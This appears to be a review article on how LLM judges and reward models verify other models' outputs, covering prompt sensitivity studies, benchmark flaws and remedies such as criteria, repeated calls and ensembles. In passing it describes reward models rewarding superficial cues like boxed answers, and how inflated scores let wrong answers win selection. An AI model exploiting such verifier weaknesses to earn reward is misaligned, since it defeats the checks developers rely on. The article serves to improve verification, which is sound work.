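# Better prompts or more models: improving verification by LLM judges and reward models

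## What verifiers do and where their errors come from

A verifier is a model that scores another model's response or decides whether to accept it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write far more than people can check, so developers use verifiers for much of the checking. A verifier may choose the best of several answers, grade outputs in a test or a live product, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some tasks can be checked without a model. A proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and unit tests catch a lot of broken code. For other tasks, the verifier is usually an LLM too, and it also makes mistakes.

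Developers who want fewer of those mistakes can rewrite the verifier's instructions (prompt refinement), ask the same model several times and combine the scores (repeated queries), or combine models with different weights (a model ensemble). These remedies differ in price and remove different errors, so it helps to know which errors a given verifier makes before choosing one.

### One question, four answers

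*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple example of a verifier's task. The question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and it comes with four model-written responses. One checks the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The other three conclude that it is obtuse because 80° is supposedly more than 90°. The verifier has to score the acute answer highest, even though all four responses look like ordinary worked solutions and the most common answer is wrong.

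*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function v(q, r) that takes a query q and a response r and returns a number. Every type below fits this definition. The types differ in whether they also take an instruction and whether they generate text before the number.

An LLM judge is a general language model with a grading prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, reprint a typical one. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10. The query and one response follow. The judge returns a paragraph ending in a number, which a script extracts. For the triangle, grading the four answers takes four separate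 calls. The judge sees only one answer in each call, so it could give two of them a 7. With other prompts, the judge sees two or four responses together and picks the best.

A discriminative reward model works differently. Its developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small component that outputs a score. The question and the response go in as one sequence, and a single number comes out with no explanation. The usual training data are pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

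P(a is better than b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training adjusts the scores r until these probabilities fit the marked pairs. If the acute answer gets 2.0 and an obtuse one gets 1.0, the model's probability that the acute answer is better is 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same probability, so you can't tell from a score alone whether a response is correct.

The input to a discriminative reward model usually contains no grading instruction. The model learned its grading standard from the training pairs, and a sentence asking for more weight on accuracy has no natural place in the input. Refining the prompt can therefore only mean changing how the input is presented: the chat formatting, a system message, or whether the response includes its working. Repeated queries don't help either, because a deterministic model of this kind returns the same score every time, as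 Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models*. (Their own design is an exception, because it draws each score from a learned distribution.) For most discriminative reward models, then, prompt refinement and repeated queries can largely be ruled out without running an experiment.

Generative reward models fall in between. They learn from preference or correctness data but write an assessment or verdict as text. The one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) started from Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. For each pair of responses, it produces two helpfulness scores and a forced ranking. Its training reward was +4 for a correct ranking, with 0.5 taken off when the ranking contradicted the scores, and a flat −8 for a verdict that a program could not read. Such a model accepts a prompt and can answer differently on a second call, so all the remedies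 can be applied to it, though it may depend on the prompt format used in training.

### Measuring a verifier

Suppose a model produces 100 responses, of which 20 are correct. Verifier A accepts 16 of the correct and 16 of the 80 wrong responses. Verifier B rejects everything.

| Measure | Definition | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 80% | 80% |
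| Precision | Share of accepted responses that are correct | 50% | undefined |
| False positive rate | Share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts | 20% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of two shares: correct responses accepted, wrong responses rejected | 80% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.49 | 0 |

Accuracy does not distinguish A, a fairly good verifier, from B, a useless one, because most of the responses are wrong and this raises B's accuracy. Balanced accuracy and kappa both show that B is useless. In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement between the verifier and the answer key, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assigns a "pass". For A, pₒ is 0.80 and pₑ is 0.608.

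The choice of measure can change the ranking of judges, even among strong models. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%, but another judge had the highest balanced accuracy. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports false positive and false negative rates alongside kappa because, in training, these rates determine which outputs the reward favours too much and which too little.

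Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It replaces pₒ with the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item, and computes the chance term from all raters' pooled verdicts. Because the calculation uses no answer key, Fleiss' kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a panel of judges that all accept the same wrong answers can get a high score.

A verifier used for selection is naturally measured by how often the answer it selects is correct. Best-of-N selection samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its success rate cannot exceed the share of questions for which at least one of the N responses is correct, which is called coverage or Pass@N. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between coverage and the success rate the generation-verification gap. It is the share of questions for which the model generated a correct answer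 but the verifier did not select one.

That gap can be very large. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 128 mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any of their selection methods, which included majority voting and reward models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap grew from about 42 points to 57. Those models are old now and today's verifiers would do better, but the mechanism has not gone away. Best-of-N selection returns only the top score, so a single wrong answer with an inflated score beats every correct answer in the pile, and each extra sample is another chance for one to turn up. (Brown and colleagues use "precision" for the ability to find correct samples in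 a collection, which is not the precision in the table.)

### RewardBench 2

Much of the evidence on improving verifiers comes from RewardBench 2, the test set that contains the triangle question. It has 1,865 questions in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In the first five, each question has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and uses its own scoring rule. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

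The first RewardBench had become too easy, partly because its mathematics items were flawed. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that the preferred response often put its final result in a box and the rejected one did not, so a verifier could score well by rewarding the box. For the new set, Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item by hand, but the factuality labels, which cover a quarter of the questions, rest on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet plus spot checks. An error that both models make would therefore end up in the answer key unless a spot check caught it.

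When the benchmark launched in 2025, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the top score, 84.1%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5% as a judge. A year later, Lail and Markham measured 71.7% for GPT-5.4 and 72.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one call per response. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% when they added a one-sentence criterion to the prompt and averaged eight calls. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Rubric System* that an LLM judge with no special training outperformed strong open reward models and trained generative judges on the benchmark. Their judge compares responses in pairs, using criteria written for each pair.

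The scores don't show that GPT-5.4 is a worse judge than the older Gemini model, because they come from studies that tested and scored models differently. Malik and colleagues tried a rating prompt and a ranking prompt on each model and reported the better result. In the rating version, they gave half a point when the correct response tied with one other. Lail and Markham used only ratings, switched off the models' reasoning, left out the ties domain and counted every tie as an error. A fifth of GPT-5.4's single-call results were ties, so half credit alone could add up to ten points to its score. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each question into three pairwise comparisons and requires all three to be right, which random guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time. Score differences between studies are therefore often not meaningful, unlike those within a single study.

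Within those limits, the benchmark helps predict how well a reward model selects responses. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and success in picking the best of 16 responses on other tasks. The link between the score and results in training is much weaker.

### Three parts of a verifier's error

A rough model of a single score is:

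score = true quality + systematic error + wording effect + call noise

Adding the terms is a simplification, because real scores are bounded and often whole numbers, and the terms interact. It is still useful because each remedy acts on different terms.

Call noise is the variation in scores when the same model scores the same response with the same prompt more than once. It occurs because language models generate words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. A temperature of zero should remove the randomness, but Lail and Markham still found differences between calls at zero, probably from rounding in the graphics processors. At their normal setting, the scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the ten-point scale. This much noise matters when two responses are nearly equal in quality, but is negligible for a clearly bad response.

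The wording effect is the part of the error that would change if someone rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning. It is easy to miss because the same wording shifts the score the same way on every call, and a developer who uses only one prompt has no scores from other wordings for comparison.

A systematic error is one the model repeats each time it judges the same item. A judge that overlooks the slip about 80° will probably overlook it again on the tenth call. While the generative judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* was being trained, all the sampled verdicts in a group chose the same side 78% of the time. Another sample would seldom have changed the outcome in those groups, whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

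Some systematic errors are specific to one model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank the outputs of the language model they were trained from slightly higher than other reward models do. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much weight 21 judges put on each of 87 qualities, such as correctness or empathy, when choosing between two responses. A judge's weights were nearly the same on separate halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 or more), but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. These differences are not all errors, because many of the response pairs had no objectively better member, but they are stable and vary between models, so combining models could average them out. However, 19 of the judges agreed on 86% of the individual qualities even when they chose different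 winners, and adding more judges does not help where they share a mistaken perception of a quality.

Querying a model repeatedly with the same prompt reduces only call noise, the random variation in scores from one call to the next. If this noise is independent across calls, averaging k scores divides its variance by k, and the average approaches the score the model tends to give for that prompt. Varying the wording between calls also averages out some of the effect of wording.

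Prompt refinement can reduce the wording effect and the systematic error that comes from applying the wrong standard. For example, the rating prompt above lists creativity as a consideration, though it has little relevance to a triangle problem. Lail and Markham's criterion for mathematics is instead valid steps and a correct final answer. Better instructions cannot, however, supply knowledge that the model lacks.

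Of the three remedies, only a model ensemble uses different weights, so it can correct errors that one model would repeat under any prompt. It removes them only to the extent that its members fail on different items. The overlap in their errors determines the panel's effective votes, which is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information. An ensemble also averages out random variation between calls, but so do repeated calls to one model, so five models should be compared with five calls to the best of them rather than with a single call.

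## How rewording an instruction changes the verdict

In experiments, rewording a judge's prompt changes many of its verdicts, even when the new wording keeps the same meaning and adds no criteria. The effect is largest when the judge gives a rating on a scale. But no wording has been reliably more accurate than the others, so searching for a better phrase is a poor way to refine a prompt. Averaging the scores from several wordings is more promising.

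### JudgeSense

A verdict may change after a rewording because of random variation between calls rather than the new words. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the two effects by giving each item to the judge four times. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. For the first task, one instruction is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." A reworded version, used with the same statement, is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

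The judge receives instruction A, the same instruction again, a reworded instruction B, and B again. The measure, called ΔJSS (JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score), is a subtraction:

ΔJSS = (agreement between A and B) − (agreement between identical calls)

A ΔJSS of −0.10 means that rewording the prompt changes ten more verdicts in a hundred than repeating it does. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of items when the prompt stayed the same and on 79.2% when the wording changed, so its ΔJSS was −0.206.

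Call noise can still hide part of the effect. Suppose a judge answers "yes" 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other. Calls with different wordings then agree 42% of the time and identical calls 58%, so ΔJSS is −0.16. A judge with no call noise that always answers "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other gets −1. The usual verdict has reversed in both cases. In general, if pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k under the two wordings, the expected value for an item is

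ΔJSS = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Noise pulls the probabilities towards each other, which makes the measured effect of rewording smaller. This happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. The judge's agreement with itself on coherence dropped to 68%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the judge had become less consistent in every way. The researchers therefore disregard any result where a judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items, which leaves 87 of 98 combinations of judge and task.

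The formula also shows that the expected value can never be positive. With enough data, even a slight difference between two wordings will count as a loss, so finding a loss greater than zero proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead tested whether the average loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges | Mean ΔJSS | Loss above 0.02 after grouping by vendor? |
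|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

The last column needs some explanation. The study accessed 25 judges through six providers, but only eight companies trained them, and seven of the judges are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they probably react similarly to particular phrases. Treating all 25 judges as independent therefore makes the averages look more precise than they are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated them as independent, the loss was significantly greater than 0.02 on all four tasks. When they grouped the judges by company, the standard errors were about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and two of the four results were no longer significant. The p-value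 for relevance rose to 0.11. The p-value for preference was 0.042, which would pass as a single test, but the correction for running four tests requires 0.025 for that result.

Rewording still reduced agreement on both tasks, and 13 of the 24 relevance results came from judges tested on too few items to detect an effect of the size observed. The failed claims therefore don't show that the losses are small. The grouping does matter, though. An earlier version of the study used three judges from one company and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after testing a wider range of judges.

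Coherence loses three times as much as factuality mainly because its five-point scale allows more possible verdicts. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four. Most of the changes were a single point, so a difference between a 3 and a 4 under one wording is weak evidence that one summary is better.

Judges also differ a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.298 on coherence and its newer Gemini 3.7 Flash only 0.062, but Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, lost 0.330. Within the Qwen3 family, a model with four times as many parameters was not consistently steadier. The judges tested were mostly small and mid-sized models, and none came from OpenAI, so the figures may not hold for the strongest judges. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, but this seems a minor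 worry with pairs as close as "factually correct" and "accurate".

Choices between two responses look fairly stable in these results, but human voters had a clear favourite in the pairs tested. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used pairs of similar quality. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged one pair for each of ten questions, 20 times with each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Random variation between calls probably explains only about one of these differences, because the majority of 20 calls matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the test did not isolate the effect of wording, and 20 cases are very few. The results suggest that close comparisons are more sensitive to the prompt, but they don't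 give a usable estimate of how much.

### Five wordings and no winner

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared five wordings of each instruction on five judge models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL) across 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, for a total of 825 conditions. They kept the temperature close to zero to limit random variation between calls.

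They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa and set two baselines. Kappa was 0.89 when they ran one prompt five times on 100 samples per model, and 0.80 when ten people rated 650 items under the same varied instructions. The human baseline is less certain than 0.80 suggests, because Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related statistic, was only 0.63 on those ratings.

In the main results of Subasic and colleagues, five wordings of an instruction agree within one model with an average kappa of 0.40 across models and tasks. This figure isolates the effect of rewording. The paper's headline result is a fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, but the paper does not define the 0.24. It most likely measures agreement across all 25 combinations of model and wording at once, since the paper describes the accompanying chart as covering both models and prompts and also reports 0.21 for yes-or-no tasks and 0.28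 for rating scales. If so, rewording lowers kappa from 0.89 to 0.40, and disagreement between models accounts for the rest of the fall.

Rewording the prompt lowered kappa to 0.40, which is still a large drop. Raising the temperature to 0.7 while keeping the prompt fixed lowered it to 0.39, so rewording changed these judges' verdicts about as much as ordinary sampling noise.

| Grading task | Scale | Mean kappa across wordings | Lowest and highest model |
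|---|---|---|---|
| Answer supported by the evidence | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Answer correct | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.85 |
| Response interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| Response specific | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| Same content as a reference | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.54 |
| Response understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15, 0.60 |
| General quality (MT-Bench prompt) | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20, 0.42 |
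| Dialogue quality | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16, 0.41 |

Some of the low values have causes other than wording. The MT-Bench prompts do not all use the same criteria. One includes helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, while another includes clarity, usefulness and appropriateness, so a good judge might well give different ratings under the two.

On yes-or-no tasks, kappa can exaggerate how much rewording changes the verdicts. If two wordings each produce 95% "yes" verdicts and agree on 93% of items, kappa is only 0.26, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Low kappas here are therefore compatible with the much milder losses that JudgeSense found on two-option tasks, where the benchmark balances the correct answers.

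None of the five wordings was best everywhere. On three datasets with human ratings, the original prompt ranked third or fourth, but its correlation with the human ratings was within 0.02 of the best wording's. When Subasic and colleagues resampled the data, the confidence intervals for the five ranks overlapped completely. They also looked for features that make a prompt more dependable, such as its description of the judge's role, its layout of the criteria and the strictness of its output format, but none consistently raised agreement between models. If a developer tries five phrasings on a small test set, the best one's lead is probably due to chance.

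Wording can still change which system ranks first. Subasic and colleagues used the same judge to rank four language models under each wording. For the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third. With the MT-Bench prompt on one dialogue dataset, no positions changed. Based on the kappas, one would expect the correctness rankings to be more stable, since the verdicts on correctness were steadier. A likely explanation is that the four models were nearly equal on SQuAD, so small shifts were enough to reorder them.

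### Stability is not accuracy

Wordings can disagree about this many items and still match human ratings equally well. An invented example with six responses, three of which deserve a pass, shows how.

| Response | Correct verdict | Judge C, wording 1 | Judge C, wording 2 | Judge D, wording 1 | Judge D, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass | **Fail** |
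| 3 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| 5 | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | **Pass** |
| 6 | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Number right | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

(Bold marks a wrong verdict.) Judge C never changes its verdict when the instruction is reworded, but most of its verdicts are wrong. It would still get the best possible score on JudgeSense, because ΔJSS doesn't use the correct answers. Judge D changes its verdict on four of the six responses, but under each wording it judges four correctly and passes three. A developer who compared only accuracy or the pass rate would conclude that rewording had no effect.

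The two judges need different remedies. If a third wording made Judge D err only on responses 3 and 6, a majority vote over the three wordings would be correct on every response. Voting over wordings doesn't help Judge C because its errors are systematic. It needs better criteria or another model.

### Averaging over wordings

Real judges make both kinds of error, so averaging should help only partly. On the three datasets with human ratings, scores from the original wording alone correlated with those ratings at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Subasic and colleagues raised these correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 by averaging the scores from all five wordings. Taking the most common score instead gave 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44, which is hardly different from using one prompt, probably because it ignores how the scores split between neighbouring ratings.

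The best-scoring rule that Subasic and colleagues tested accepts a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it. Its correlations on the three datasets were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, but it gives no score when there is no such majority, which happens for 41% of items on rating scales. Those are presumably the harder items, and leaving them out inflates the correlations. When the average was used to fill the gaps, the correlations became 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, lower than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Plain averaging looks like the safer choice for a verifier that has to score every response.

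Finding the consensus takes five calls per response. To use fewer, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus, and tried the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They report that this recovers 86% of the consensus decisions with about two calls on average. That average is probably too low for rating scales, because it applies the classifier's 69% success rate on first verdicts that match the consensus to all verdicts. On rating scales only 44% of first verdicts match, and with that share the classifier's error rates imply about three calls. On yes-or-no tasks the first verdict matched the consensus 95% of the time, so there is little reason to use more wordings.

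The experiment did not test five calls with a single wording, so some of the gain may come from asking five times. Subasic and colleagues also found that combining wordings gave more reliable verdicts than combining models. That is weak evidence about accuracy, because one model repeats its systematic errors under every wording, which makes its verdicts more consistent.

### Rigid answer matching

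Prompt sensitivity may be mostly an artefact of bad scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks in 12 wordings and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional way applies a fixed rule, such as comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options or searching its response for an answer in a set format. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong. The other way used an LLM judge to compare each response with the correct answer.

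Under the fixed rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, the rule's script recognised equivalent formulas, so the rankings were already stable and the rule did as well as a judge.

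This is good evidence that older studies exaggerated how much wording affects the models under test. It does not settle how much wording affects judges, because Hua and colleagues varied the question prompt and kept the judge's instruction fixed. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point in reply, and argue that if benchmarks now rely on judges to absorb the variation, someone has to measure how much variation the judges add. They also argue that lenient matching is not an issue when a judge picks from a few fixed labels.

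Their reply is convincing for the largest effect, though formatting still matters somewhat. JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, and for a few judges 5% to 9% of the relevance answers were unreadable. For every judge, less than 1% of the coherence answers were unreadable, so unreadable answers cannot explain the loss of 0.181 on coherence. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* also had a much easier job, since it only had to match a response to a known answer. Being stable on that task does not guarantee that a judge will be stable when it rates a summary from 1 to 5.

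### Reward models

A discriminative reward model usually has no instruction to reword, but it can be just as sensitive to the wording of the question and the responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes resemble everyday variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, while others are deliberately awkward, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of the text. Across ten of the leading reward models of the time, seven discriminative and three generative, accuracy fell for both types and at all sizes. The discriminative model that led on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

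In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct responses have boxed answers. When Wu and colleagues boxed the answers in the wrong responses instead, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had partly learned to score boxed answers higher, a systematic error that the original benchmark could not detect.

Ordinary paraphrasing has a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way and found that paraphrases lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on chat, 7 on harder chat items, 12 on safety and 5 on reasoning. Over all the changes together, the drops ranged from 9 to 21 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the meaning.

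Their remedy is to train the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a question x, a response y with human score s, and a paraphrase ỹ, training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term fits the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions' scores. With α set to 10, the average accuracy lost when chat items were altered fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, even though the model had seen only paraphrases in training and most of the changes tested were of other types. Accuracy on the original chat items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but on the altered items it rose from 78.3% to 82.6%. Accuracy on altered safety items fell slightly. The steadier model also chose better responses in best-of-64 selection, according to an LLM judge. This remedy requires retraining, so it can't help someone who only has access to a finished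 reward model.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later applied the reWordBench changes to reward models built on several base models, including Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, to compare training methods. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote requests that each call for a particular style, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers, and phrased each request in three ways. For each request, the reward model ranks four responses, only one of which has the right style. It counts as consistent only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings.

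The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Discriminative models tended to combine accuracy with consistency better than generative ones, which appeared to lose some consistency as they gained accuracy.

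## What prompt refinement gains and where the gains stop

Adding information to a judge's prompt, such as a criterion suited to the task, often makes the judge more accurate, while rewording the prompt rarely does. The gain from added information is usually two to four percentage points of accuracy, and it can be larger when the judge has to reproduce human grades rather than pick the best response. Later rounds of refinement tend to gain little, because they correct some verdicts but make others wrong, or because they fit the prompt to the items used to test it.

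### What each addition supplies

| Addition to the prompt | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The qualities that count |
| Reference answer | The correct result for this question |
| Scored examples | What a response with a given score looks like |
| Distribution of grades | How often each grade should occur |
| Output format | Nothing about the task, but fewer unusable verdicts |
| Reasoning before the score | Nothing about the task, but more computation before the verdict |

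A reference answer changes the judge's job the most. With "acute and scalene" in the prompt, the judge of the triangle question only has to check whether two answers match. Hua and colleagues used this kind of judge and got very stable results. But someone has to know the answer already, so this method cannot be used for new questions or most open-ended writing. The other additions apply more widely, and most of the experiments test them.

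### One sentence of criteria

Lail and Markham wrote one sentence for each of five RewardBench 2 domains and added it to the rating prompt. For safety, for example, they told the judge to focus on whether the response appropriately refuses harmful requests. They finalized the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not keep only those that happened to score well.

With one call per response, the added sentence of criteria raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. With eight calls averaged, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%. Averaging had already removed most of the noise between calls, so the remaining gain of 2.1 points probably comes from a better grading standard. The standard deviation of scores for a single response also barely changed, at 0.31 with the criteria and 0.32 without. The sentence added a few words of input to each call.

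The averages hide large differences between domains. These are the results with eight calls, before and after adding the criteria:

| Domain | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 86.7 → 89.1 | 84.7 → 87.1 |
| Focus | 495 | 81.8 → 82.8 | 83.2 → 82.8 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 74.9 → 79.2 | 89.0 → 75.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 159 | 44.7 → 48.8 | 52.9 → 59.6 |
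| Safety | 441 | 92.1 → 93.2 | 88.0 → 91.9 |
| All | 1,753 | 81.5 → 83.6 | 82.7 → 83.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 13.7 points on mathematics, or about 25 questions. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 4 points and the score also fell with a single call, from 75.3% to 68.1%. The cause is unclear, but one guess is that Sonnet marked down correct answers with loosely explained steps, because the sentence is about whether the reasoning is valid and the steps are correct. The same sentence helped GPT-5.4 and made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5.

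Sonnet's overall score still rose by 0.7 points, because mathematics makes up only a tenth of the questions and gains in other domains outweighed the loss. A developer who looked only at the overall score would adopt the new prompt and get a much worse judge of mathematics. Checking each type of task separately is therefore worthwhile, even when a criterion looks as harmless as this one.

The method also requires knowing each question's domain. The benchmark provides this label, but a live product would need a classifier, and a misclassified question would get the wrong criterion.

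### Criteria learned from mistakes

Developers don't always know which criterion is missing. In *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for missing criteria in the judge's mistakes. They had GPT-4o judge 500 pairs of responses with known preferences, and it chose the wrong response in 92. For each mistake, they gave GPT-4o the correct label and had it write a criterion, with a scoring guide, that might have prevented the error. One question asked what type of resource a sentence about video conferencing describes. The annotators preferred the short answer "Human resource", but GPT-4o had chosen a long digression about the environment. GPT-4o then wrote a criterion against extensive but tangential information.

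Li and colleagues kept only criteria that corrected the mistake they were written for. After filtering out vague ones, they chose the 16 that corrected the most mistakes overall. To judge a new pair, GPT-4o first gives an ordinary verdict and then compares the responses under each criterion in a separate call. The 16 results replace the first verdict only if at least 11 agree.

They tested this on parts of the original RewardBench, which had played no role in writing the criteria:

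| Method (GPT-4o) | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 87.2% |
| 16 votes, fixed criteria | 87.4% |
| Learned criteria together in one prompt | 86.9% |
| In-context examples | 82.0% |
| 16 votes, learned criteria, simple majority | 86.8% |
| 16 votes, learned criteria, at least 11 must agree | 90.5% |

The fixed criteria gained almost nothing from 16 votes, so the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. The learned criteria didn't improve the overall result by themselves either. Li and colleagues chose them by how many mistakes they reversed, without counting the correct verdicts they would also reverse. Under a simple majority, agreement rose from 71.6% to 87.8% on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, but fell to 77.2% on AlpacaEval, where the ordinary prompt already scored 96.6%.

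Requiring 11 votes kept most of the gain on LLMBar (85.2%) and most of the original accuracy on AlpacaEval (92.8%). Criteria written from a judge's failures help on similar items, but they need a safeguard on items the judge already gets right.

### Examples and the grading scale

Lail and Markham also tried adding a scored example to the prompt. For each question, they had GPT-5.4 score a response to another question from the same domain, then showed the judge the other question, the response and its score. With one call per response, an example with a wrong response raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, and one with a correct response raised it to 72.4%. An example from a different domain also gave 72.4%, so matching the domain didn't seem to matter.

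With eight calls, the benefit disappeared, as accuracy was 81.7% with the example and 81.5% without it. Combining the example with the criteria gave 82.6%, no better than the 83.6% from the criteria alone. On GPT-5.4 mini, adding the example to the criteria lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 79.2%.

This kind of example was unlikely to help much. Its score came from GPT-5.4 itself, so it added no outside information about what score the response deserved. The judge also saw the same example with all four responses to a question. If the example made the judge one point stricter on all four, their order would stay the same.

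A uniform shift matters much more when the judge has to match human grades. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 undergraduate essays from three UK universities. Their prompts gave no criteria, a summary or the full rubric; gave no information about the distribution of marks, the distribution, or the distribution with a warning that models bunch marks in the middle; and asked the model to score directly, score separate qualities, or weigh the evidence for a grade band. They tried all 27 combinations on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

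The table gives the root-mean-square error in marks out of 100, a typical error that weights large misses more heavily.

| University | Predicting the average mark for every essay | Best model and prompt | Worst model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.95 | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) |
| B | 11.44 | 9.74 (GPT-5.4) | 13.89 (Gemini) |
| C | 7.02 | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) |

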